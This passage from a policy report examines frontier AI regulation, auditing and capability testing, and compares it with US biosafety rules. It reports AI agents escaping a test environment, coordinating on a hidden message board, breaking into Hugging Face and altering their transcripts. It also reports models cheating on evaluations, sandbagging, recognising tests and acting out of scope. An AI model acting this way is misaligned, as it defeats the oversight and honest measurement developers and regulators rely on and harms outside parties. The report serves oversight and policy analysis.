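- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
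- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the rule about deception seems likely to apply. OpenAI could argue that escaping from a test environment is not deceiving the company, or that the episode did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. A regulator might disagree, but a developer could accept either argument in good faith and file nothing.

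*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before governments write stricter rules. Acting too early could lock in bad policies, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

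That argument works well for published frameworks, which anyone can read and compare, but less well for incidents, because the definition is narrow and the reports are secret. Singer and colleagues themselves conclude that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also say the law empowers public bodies to verify companies' claims. SB 53 lets the state punish false claims but gives it few tools for detecting them.

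### The suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The title page does not cite SB 53.

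Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models and tested them in an environment it should have known was flawed. He says the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. He also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its monitoring and breaking its own internal policies. Breaking internal policies resembles a breach of SB 53, which penalises a large developer for not following its published framework. But a company's internal policies may differ from that framework, and Bonta can pursue his claims without showing that they match.

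Neither claim depends on the compute threshold, so Bonta does not have to prove that the models involved used more than 10^26 operations or that OpenAI belongs in any oversight tier. The older laws also offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. SB 53 provides for fines against developers, while Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

He seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), much less than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents once each against the two named defendants, the fines would come to $400,000. If it counted every user OpenAI had misled, they could be much larger.

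The investigation shows what a state can learn by using legal force. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. According to the complaint, the company told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. But Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. He did not get the detail he would need to judge how serious each incident was.

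An OpenAI spokesperson said that California's suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and shared information with Bonta's office.

### What an audit could conclude

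Bonta began investigating after an attack had become public, whereas an auditor could look for broken promises before anything goes wrong. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from asking companies to document their safety processes to asking them to show that those processes work as intended. Large developers will need their first audit from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

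According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor will examine compliance with the law's framework requirements. Suppose a company's framework promises to test every new model for hacking ability and to delay the release of any model that scores above 70 on a certain test. A competent auditor should be able to check from the company's records whether the tests took place, what the scores were, and whether the company delayed release when it had promised to.

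It is much harder to tell whether 70 is a safe limit. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with accounting standards that the company did not write. AI safety has no comparable standard. SB 53, which Illinois largely copied, requires developers to describe their approach to each subject but sets no minimum, so a company that promised very little could pass its audit by keeping those promises.

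Penalties for breaking a framework may encourage companies to write vague ones. Auditors and prosecutors can hold a company to a precise limit, but they would find it almost impossible to show that it had broken a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards". Publishing the frameworks provides some protection, because researchers and customers can compare them and criticise vague ones, but only if they care enough to do so.

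California may try to supply the missing standard. A state report of 18 November, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), recommends that the state set baseline safety standards, rather than leaving them to companies, and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. But the American Enterprise Institute warns that detailed rules can go out of date quickly. An auditor could then confirm that a company had passed a test that no longer measured the most serious risks.

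*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that auditors verify a company's claims and also judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Auditors would examine the whole company instead of one model at a time, because a model used only internally can still cause harm.

They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

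- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors have limited access, depend heavily on what the company tells them, and can mostly speak about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more confidential information, so that they rely less on the company's statements and can assess risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
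- **AAL-3** would require auditors to take still less on trust. It is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes this level as "treaty-grade".

A clean audit below AAL-4 would prove little about training compute, because only an AAL-4 audit is meant to catch a developer that falsifies all its records consistently. A lower-level audit could still catch careless mistakes and force a dishonest company to lie to more people, including some who could later testify.

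An Illinois auditor will see only companies that already accept that they are large frontier developers, the same weakness as in the federal FRONTIER Act. But the auditor could ask whether a model that such a company left out of its framework really used fewer than 10^26 operations. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should see, among other things, records of how a company allocates its compute.

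### Who the auditors are and what they can see

The Illinois law has rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and access, and on publishing the results, but the developer still hires the auditor. A firm that wants the contract again next year has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose several remedies:

- Auditors would disclose their financial ties to developers.
- Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.
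- People moving between auditors and AI companies, in either direction, would have to wait before taking up the new job.
- A non-profit "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by the government, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Several of their co-authors work for organisations that test AI models or might carry out audits, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and would benefit from more demand for this work. That is a reason to scrutinise how much auditing they recommend, but less of a reason to doubt their proposals for making audits independent.

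Waiting periods would be hard to enforce, because few people have the necessary skills and many have worked on several sides. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). The Decoder reports that AVERI was raising money for a staff of 14 and that its donors include employees of leading AI companies. One contributor to Carnegie's report has since moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to California's Office of Emergency Services.

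Giving auditors more access increases the harm a leak could do to the developer. Illinois legislators added protocols for protecting proprietary information after Anthropic and others raised concerns, according to Rewind 93.5. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The full audit report would go to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a summary or a redacted version and would have to trust the auditor about the rest.

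California has begun to regulate auditors before requiring any frontier developer to hire one. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may audit the controls that companies need to comply with state law. Illinois's audits begin a year before that deadline, so its first auditors may have no California accreditation unless officials finish early. Newsom has ordered agencies to speed up work on both laws.

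OpenAI supported the two laws. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed them because they would create a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing. That concern is reasonable for a company that might face different auditors in each state. Illinois partly addresses it for federal rules. According to Morrison Foerster, the state's emergency agency must designate any federal requirements, including on audits, that are equivalent to its own or stricter. However, there is currently no federal audit requirement for the agency to designate.

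A yearly audit can also go out of date within weeks, as a company changes its models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each finding and withdraw it automatically when those conditions no longer hold. A California bill introduced on 7 December, AB 1, would go further by placing independent safety auditors inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). An auditor who is there every day could notice a large training run that a visitor would miss, but might come to see the company's staff as colleagues.

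The bill would also strengthen enforcement and lower California's compute threshold to 10^25 operations, the European level, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that strongly supports it. Bonta and his department co-sponsor the bill. A companion bill, SB 27, would limit the share of compute that companies can devote to AI research. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that both bills could conflict with a federal draft that would override state rules on AI development for three years.

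### Sorting companies instead of models

States could avoid some of the problems of counting compute by relying more on facts about the company, such as its revenue and research spending. These figures already appear in its accounts, so nobody has to decide whether synthetic data counts or what utilisation a cluster achieved.

A company-based trigger also suits duties that apply to the whole organisation rather than a single model, such as whistleblower channels, security against theft and rules for internal experiments. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk comes from how models, hardware and management interact. For example, experimental models caused the Hugging Face attack through a badly secured test environment. If the law regulates the company itself, the company cannot escape these duties by keeping each model just below 10^26 operations.

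The present laws are not purely company-based, because a company has to meet both the compute test and the revenue test to count as large. A company that wants to stay out of the tier needs to fail only one test, and will naturally dispute the one that is harder to check. Removing the compute test would bring in banks and supermarkets with more than $500 million in revenue, so a purely company-based rule would need a more specific test, such as spending on AI research and development.

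Research spending is also a better early sign than revenue, because a laboratory has to pay for chips and staff before it has anything to sell. Under SB 53, a company that earned nothing last year is not a large developer this year, even if its sales have since reached $2 billion. The law also counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, are controlled by it or share an owner with it. A rich parent company therefore cannot avoid the threshold by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales, but money from investors who lack control does not count. A weakness of spending tests is that companies have some freedom to decide which costs they call research.

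The main objection to the revenue threshold is that a small company can build a dangerous model. A start-up with no customers could raise the roughly $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimate a 10^26 FLOP training run would cost. Under SB 53, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one. It would have to publish the basic report and disclose incidents, but would not need a safety framework or face the law's fines.

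Defenders of narrow rules accept this risk to avoid burdening companies that are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* makes that case in its title. The Legislature took a similar view in SB 53, but conceded that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require more legislation.

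That future may arrive sooner for some abilities than for others. A small company could develop a model with one dangerous skill, such as hacking, through distillation or extra training of an open-weight model, while its financial accounts looked ordinary and its own compute stayed far below 10^26 operations. Someone would have to test the model itself to find out that it was dangerous.

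## Outside testing of what a model can do

Outside testers can often confirm that a model has crossed a capability threshold, but rarely that it hasn't. A model that takes over a realistic test network has shown that it can attack such a network. If it fails, the tester may have given it poor tools, too little time or too few attempts. A developer that wants to avoid a tier's duties therefore has to claim that its model is below the threshold, which is harder to check than a claim that it is above.

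### From a harmful ability to a score

A tester must complete six steps to place a model above or below a threshold. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has carried out most of them for one harmful ability: attacking a company's computer network without human help.

1. Define the ability. "Good at hacking" is too vague to test, so the tester has to specify the target, its defences and how much help the model gets.
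2. Choose a measurable stand-in. AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.
3. Obtain access. Public versions of many models refuse to help with hacking, and only the developer can supply a closed model without those safeguards.
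4. Elicit the ability. AISI does this with prompts that encourage the model to plan and with tools such as a command line. It let models use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt on the network.
5. Score the attempts, checking that the model did not cheat.
6. Compare the score with the threshold. Someone has to decide, preferably in advance, whether one takeover in ten attempts is enough.

AISI publishes scores but does not assign models to a legal tier, so others must decide which tier a model belongs in. Its simulated network, The Last Ones, has no human defenders and does not penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that a model that succeeds there can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them.

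### Why a failure proves less than a success

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over The Last Ones, a simulated network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It failed on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. AISI warned that this failure did not show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office systems.

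AISI then received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this checkpoint took over Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. If a regulator had placed Mythos Preview in a lower tier because of the April failure, that placement would have been out of date within about a month.

A model can also fail because of the tester's settings. On a separate set of shorter hacking tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time. Under that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. It solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. On The Last Ones, scores were still rising when models reached 100 million tokens, so the published results probably understate what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

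### How many attempts are enough?

Suppose a model has the same probability of success, *p*, on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest success rate that 30 failures leave plausible at 95 per cent confidence, a tester sets that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^30 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

A model that never succeeds in 30 attempts could still have a true success rate of almost 10 per cent. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same figure, unless there are very few attempts.

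| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

A low success rate per attempt offers little protection if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, 22 independent attempts give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success.

Small samples also make successes hard to interpret. In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model took over The Last Ones once in ten attempts. That result fits any true success rate from 0.3 to 45 per cent. If the true rate was 10 per cent, all ten attempts would fail 35 per cent of the time. The assessment's conclusion that Kimi K3 can attack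 small, weakly defended networks therefore depended on a single run.

The same assessment tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. The model never turned one into an attack that could run any code the attacker chose, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. The formula gives an upper limit of 7 per cent on Kimi K3's success rate. But these were 41 different tasks on one piece of software, so the limit is weak evidence about how well the model could attack anything else.

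When two models have similar scores, a threshold that falls between those scores may separate the models only by chance. GPT-5.5's and Mythos Preview's scores on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks differed by less than the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

These calculations account only for chance. If weak elicitation, such as a bad prompt, causes all 300 attempts to fail, the upper limit will be misleadingly low, and more attempts will not correct it.

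### An outside result that contradicted the developer

CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI found it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

Much of the difference came from the choice of tests. CAISI used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 91. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. In hacking the scores were 32 and 46 per cent, although CAISI estimated DeepSeek's figure from a subset of the tasks.

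CAISI took sensible precautions. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, gave every model the same budgets, and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score to check that it was running the model properly. It didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation because the model's parameters are public. The main reason to treat the results with caution is that a US agency was judging a foreign competitor, partly with tests that outsiders cannot repeat. This is a milder form of the problem with the classified federal cyber benchmark.

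DeepSeek may still have reported every score accurately. A developer can give a misleading picture just by choosing favourable tests. DeepSeek's figures made its model look stronger, but a company that wanted to stay below a capability threshold could choose tests that made its model look weaker.

### An outside test that could not settle the tier

The non-profit METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

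In June 2026, METR (2026) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tested both the final model and a version without safeguards, and could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

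| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, since a model that cheated on a task might also have solved it without cheating, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

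METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's system of capability tiers. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI itself had supplied.

OpenAI's review rights are another reason for caution. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR reported that this review changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

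METR's test can be informative when a model is well within its range. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessors.

### Who decides that a model has crossed a line

OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework and classifies its own models under it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and OpenAI applies safeguards accordingly. The card treats none of them as High in AI self-improvement.

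METR's conclusion did not confirm that last decision. Critical is the tier above High, so a model below Critical can still be High. That left OpenAI to decide whether GPT-5.6 Sol had crossed the High threshold.

A company can treat a model as High without proving that the model has the ability in question. This is sensible, since failing to find an ability in tests is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. Outsiders also have less reason to question the decision because the company is accepting extra work. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. Outside checking is most needed when a company decides that a model is below a threshold, but an outside tester can usually only advise the company.

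### Models that recognise or exploit a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it. AISI reported that, despite its precautions, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the test environment.

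Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters most for tests of behaviour, such as whether it obeys restrictions. If a model recognises a hacking test and tries its hardest, its score is still good evidence of what it can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accepts that a lack of observed failures does not prove the model is reliable in other settings.

A capability test can understate what a model can do if the model recognizes the test and performs badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI studied ten ways of detecting sandbagging in an "auditing game", in which one team trained some models to underperform and another team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Training the models further on correct answers brought out the hidden ability, but it also raised the scores of some models that were not sandbagging. Such training therefore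 helps measure ability, but a jump in score does not prove that a model was sandbagging.

Fine-tuning a model also shows testers what someone could do with it after downloading it. In October 2026, AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. Removing the material worked as a safeguard, but fine-tuning could sometimes undo it. A tester who only prompted such a model could place it in too low a tier.

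Cheating is more common than proven sandbagging. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Models searched for solutions online and attacked the systems hosting the tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, so testers cannot assume that weaker models cheat less.

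Reading a model's chain of thought helps testers catch cheating and sandbagging. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. But it warned that a later model that misbehaved much less might only have learned to avoid detection. Outsiders would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems to tell whether this had happened.

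A chain of thought also records only the reasoning that a model writes down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that OpenAI's Astra can complete half of the test tasks that take people 15 to 40 minutes without writing out any reasoning. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models might pass seven minutes on this measure by 2028. Testers can still learn a lot from chains of thought, but a harmless-looking one is becoming weaker evidence that a model is not concealing anything.

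### Tests and results that expire

Benchmarks become less informative as models improve. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest short-form hacking tasks on every attempt, even with the 2.5 million token limit. Evaluators can still use those tasks to check that a new model is at least that capable, but not to measure how far it exceeds that level. If the threshold lies beyond the hardest task, they can't tell from a perfect score whether the model has crossed it.

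AISI is building harder tests, including networks with active defenders. These tests may not stay hard for long. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and later models exceeded that trend.

A result can also go out of date because the developer improves the model, as with the two versions of Mythos Preview. A tier decision should therefore specify the version tested, the tools used and the test date. Frequent retesting would be safer, but testers are short of staff and time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements may come some time after a model's release, and that METR may skip some models.

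### The Hugging Face break-in

A capability test can cause harm if the model escapes the test. OpenAI's July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, began with a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a specified software flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

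OpenAI didn't know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its own role on 21 July, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*.

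OpenAI then let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate. In their August report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the attack:

- On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages for other agents in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.
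- On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face passwords or keys exposed on the internet and posted them to the board.
- On 11 July, agents used a malicious dataset to read files on a Hugging Face server, and later gained the ability to run their own code there. About 700 agents joined the attack.
- Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

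The investigation also revealed serious faults in the test. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw, which encouraged agents to look for ways to cheat. Within hours, agents on the board worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. OpenAI's scoring software did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so every agent could have got a perfect score without hacking anything.

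The agents withheld these flags because they wrongly expected a stricter scorer. They had concluded from the benchmark's published description that a scorer would examine their transcripts, the records of what each agent wrote and did. Much of the Hugging Face attack was an attempt to learn how that scorer worked. If the agents had understood how the real scorer worked, OpenAI might have recorded a very high score for hacking ability even though the test had not measured it. A regulator who saw only the score could not have noticed the problem.

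The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained such substitutions. The ones found were all small trials, but the investigators could not rule out better-hidden ones. An auditor relying on such records needs a copy that the agents cannot alter.

### What the investigators could see

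Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They read transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning, examined the message board and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the unreleased research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved, because OpenAI had shut it down. They also had to request data from OpenAI rather than search its systems themselves.

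The later visits greatly improved the evidence. At first, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some they already had. To test whether the collection was complete, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and checked whether it included the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the collection included the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant activity. Other auditors could use the same method to test whether a company has handed over all of its records.

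The three investigators had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The agents made mistakes and sometimes described malicious acts too charitably. The investigators found no deliberate deception by the agents but were not confident they would have caught it.

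Without this access, outsiders could have learned from Hugging Face that someone had broken in and how. They could not have independently confirmed how many agents took part, how the agents coordinated, or that some had altered their transcripts. They might also have misunderstood the motive. Early reports, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, stated that the agents' motive was to steal the benchmark's solutions, but the agents' written reasoning showed that they were mainly trying to understand the scorer.

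The investigation covered only seven agreed questions, and the investigators saw almost nothing from before 7 July or after 13 July. OpenAI says its agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after the Hugging Face attack. The investigators did not check these claims or assess whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a LessWrong forum post about the findings, criticised the investigation's narrow scope, and one argued that it should not be called independent. That goes too far, since the investigators took no payment and stated that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those they noted. But they also admitted that worries about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders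 had influenced some of their edits. A legal right to investigate would reduce that pressure.

Outside testers can lose control of models too. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 of its own test runs and found 19 out-of-scope actions in ten of them, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off filters against misuse. Those conditions help reveal a model's full ability, but they also increase the damage it can do if it acts outside the test.

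After the attack, OpenAI built a new test of whether a model exceeds its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded it in 48 per cent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Later in September, AISI reported that in its own simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be right because the tests covered different situations, but a regulator who saw only OpenAI's figure would have had far too favourable a view of Astra.

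## Publicly funded laboratories and dual-use research

METR and Redwood Research could investigate OpenAI's agents only because OpenAI agreed to it. A government that pays for research has more leverage because it can require access to records as a condition of funding and stop paying if it doesn't get them. US agencies have tried this for years with dual-use research in the life sciences, which has a legitimate purpose but could also produce results that cause serious harm. For example, a study of how a flu virus spreads may help vaccine makers but also show someone how to make the virus spread faster.

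### The 2024 policy and its replacement

In May 2024, the Biden administration issued a policy that sorted risky biological research into two categories. Category 1 covered work with listed pathogens and toxins if the work could be expected to have one of nine outcomes, such as resistance to treatment, and if someone could misuse its results with little or no modification. Category 2 covered work likely to produce or use a pathogen altered so that it could cause a pandemic.

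The scientist made the first assessment. A committee at the scientist's institution, called an institutional review entity, then checked that assessment, weighed the risks and benefits, and drafted a plan to reduce the risks. The funding agency had to approve the plan before the work began, and the agency's parent department also had to review Category 2 proposals.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement within 120 days. The order also suspended federal funding for research that might be "dangerous gain-of-function", meaning experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous. In their study of how biosafety staff interpreted the 2024 policy, Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) say the government introduced and then quickly rescinded it.

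The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. It drops the list of pathogens and applies to any biological agent. It lists seven outcomes instead, including greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment, a wider range of hosts and the revival of an extinct pathogen. If such an outcome could also have significant negative consequences for society, the tier depends on how likely the outcome is.

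| Likelihood of a listed outcome | Tier | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The work seeks or achieves it, or has a substantial risk of doing so | Dangerous gain-of-function | No federal funding |
| Experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood" | Potential dangerous gain-of-function | Funding only after an independent body recommends it |
| Technically possible but highly unlikely | Neither | The scientist attests to this in writing |

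The scientist applying for the grant makes the first estimate of how likely the research is to lead to a dangerous outcome. A high estimate ends the application, a moderate one delays it by about three months, and a low one causes no delay. An AI developer whose model is close to a compute threshold has a similar reason to give a low estimate of its training compute, but a regulator can check that estimate against chip logs after training. If a dangerous outcome never occurs, nobody can tell whether the scientist's estimate was honest.

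### Who checks the scientist's answer

The 2026 policy has more checks than its predecessor. An official at the institution must certify each application as accurate, under penalty of law. The funding agency reviews the attestations for proposals it is considering and looks for risky work that the scientist did not flag. A single government-wide body reviews potentially dangerous work and should respond within 90 days. If a funded project turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop and notify the agency within 24 hours.

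The review body may also audit up to 25 per cent of negative attestations each year, chosen at random. At the full rate, an institution that files three false attestations has a 58 per cent chance of having at least one audited (1 − 0.75^3). This is an upper limit, because the policy permits audits but does not require them. An auditor who rereads a proposal can notice that the scientist put it in the wrong tier, but would have to visit the laboratory or read its notebooks to find out whether the experiments matched the proposal.

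An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for life-science grants for up to five years. Grant recipients must also accept that compliance is "material", as the False Claims Act uses the term, to the government's decision to pay them. That law lets private citizens, including employees, sue on the government's behalf over false claims for payment and keep a share of what they recover. A technician who knows that an attestation is false could therefore have a financial reason to report it. California's whistleblower rules for AI developers do not offer this incentive.

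These requirements apply only to institutions that receive federal money. Each year, those institutions must also report risky work funded by anyone else. A company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures. According to the policy, Congress would have to pass a law to stop dangerous research everywhere.

SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording will complicate the rules. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, said the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, said it was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. The 虎嗅网 article that reports both comments also says that officials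 paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. These pauses support the worry that the policy could be too strict, although they came before the new definitions.

The new checks also depend on guidance from each agency, which was due on 17 November 2026. The National Institutes of Health notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects paused until the agency sets its own requirements. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of policy changes for researchers, was still advising institutions to watch for that guidance. In practice, projects already flagged therefore remained under the 2025 pause.

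### What the rules ask about computational work

The 2024 policy encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee computer models that could directly enable someone to design a dangerous pathogen. The 2026 policy is no stricter. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the new policy does not ban funding for biological research that uses AI. Instead, the White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor the field.

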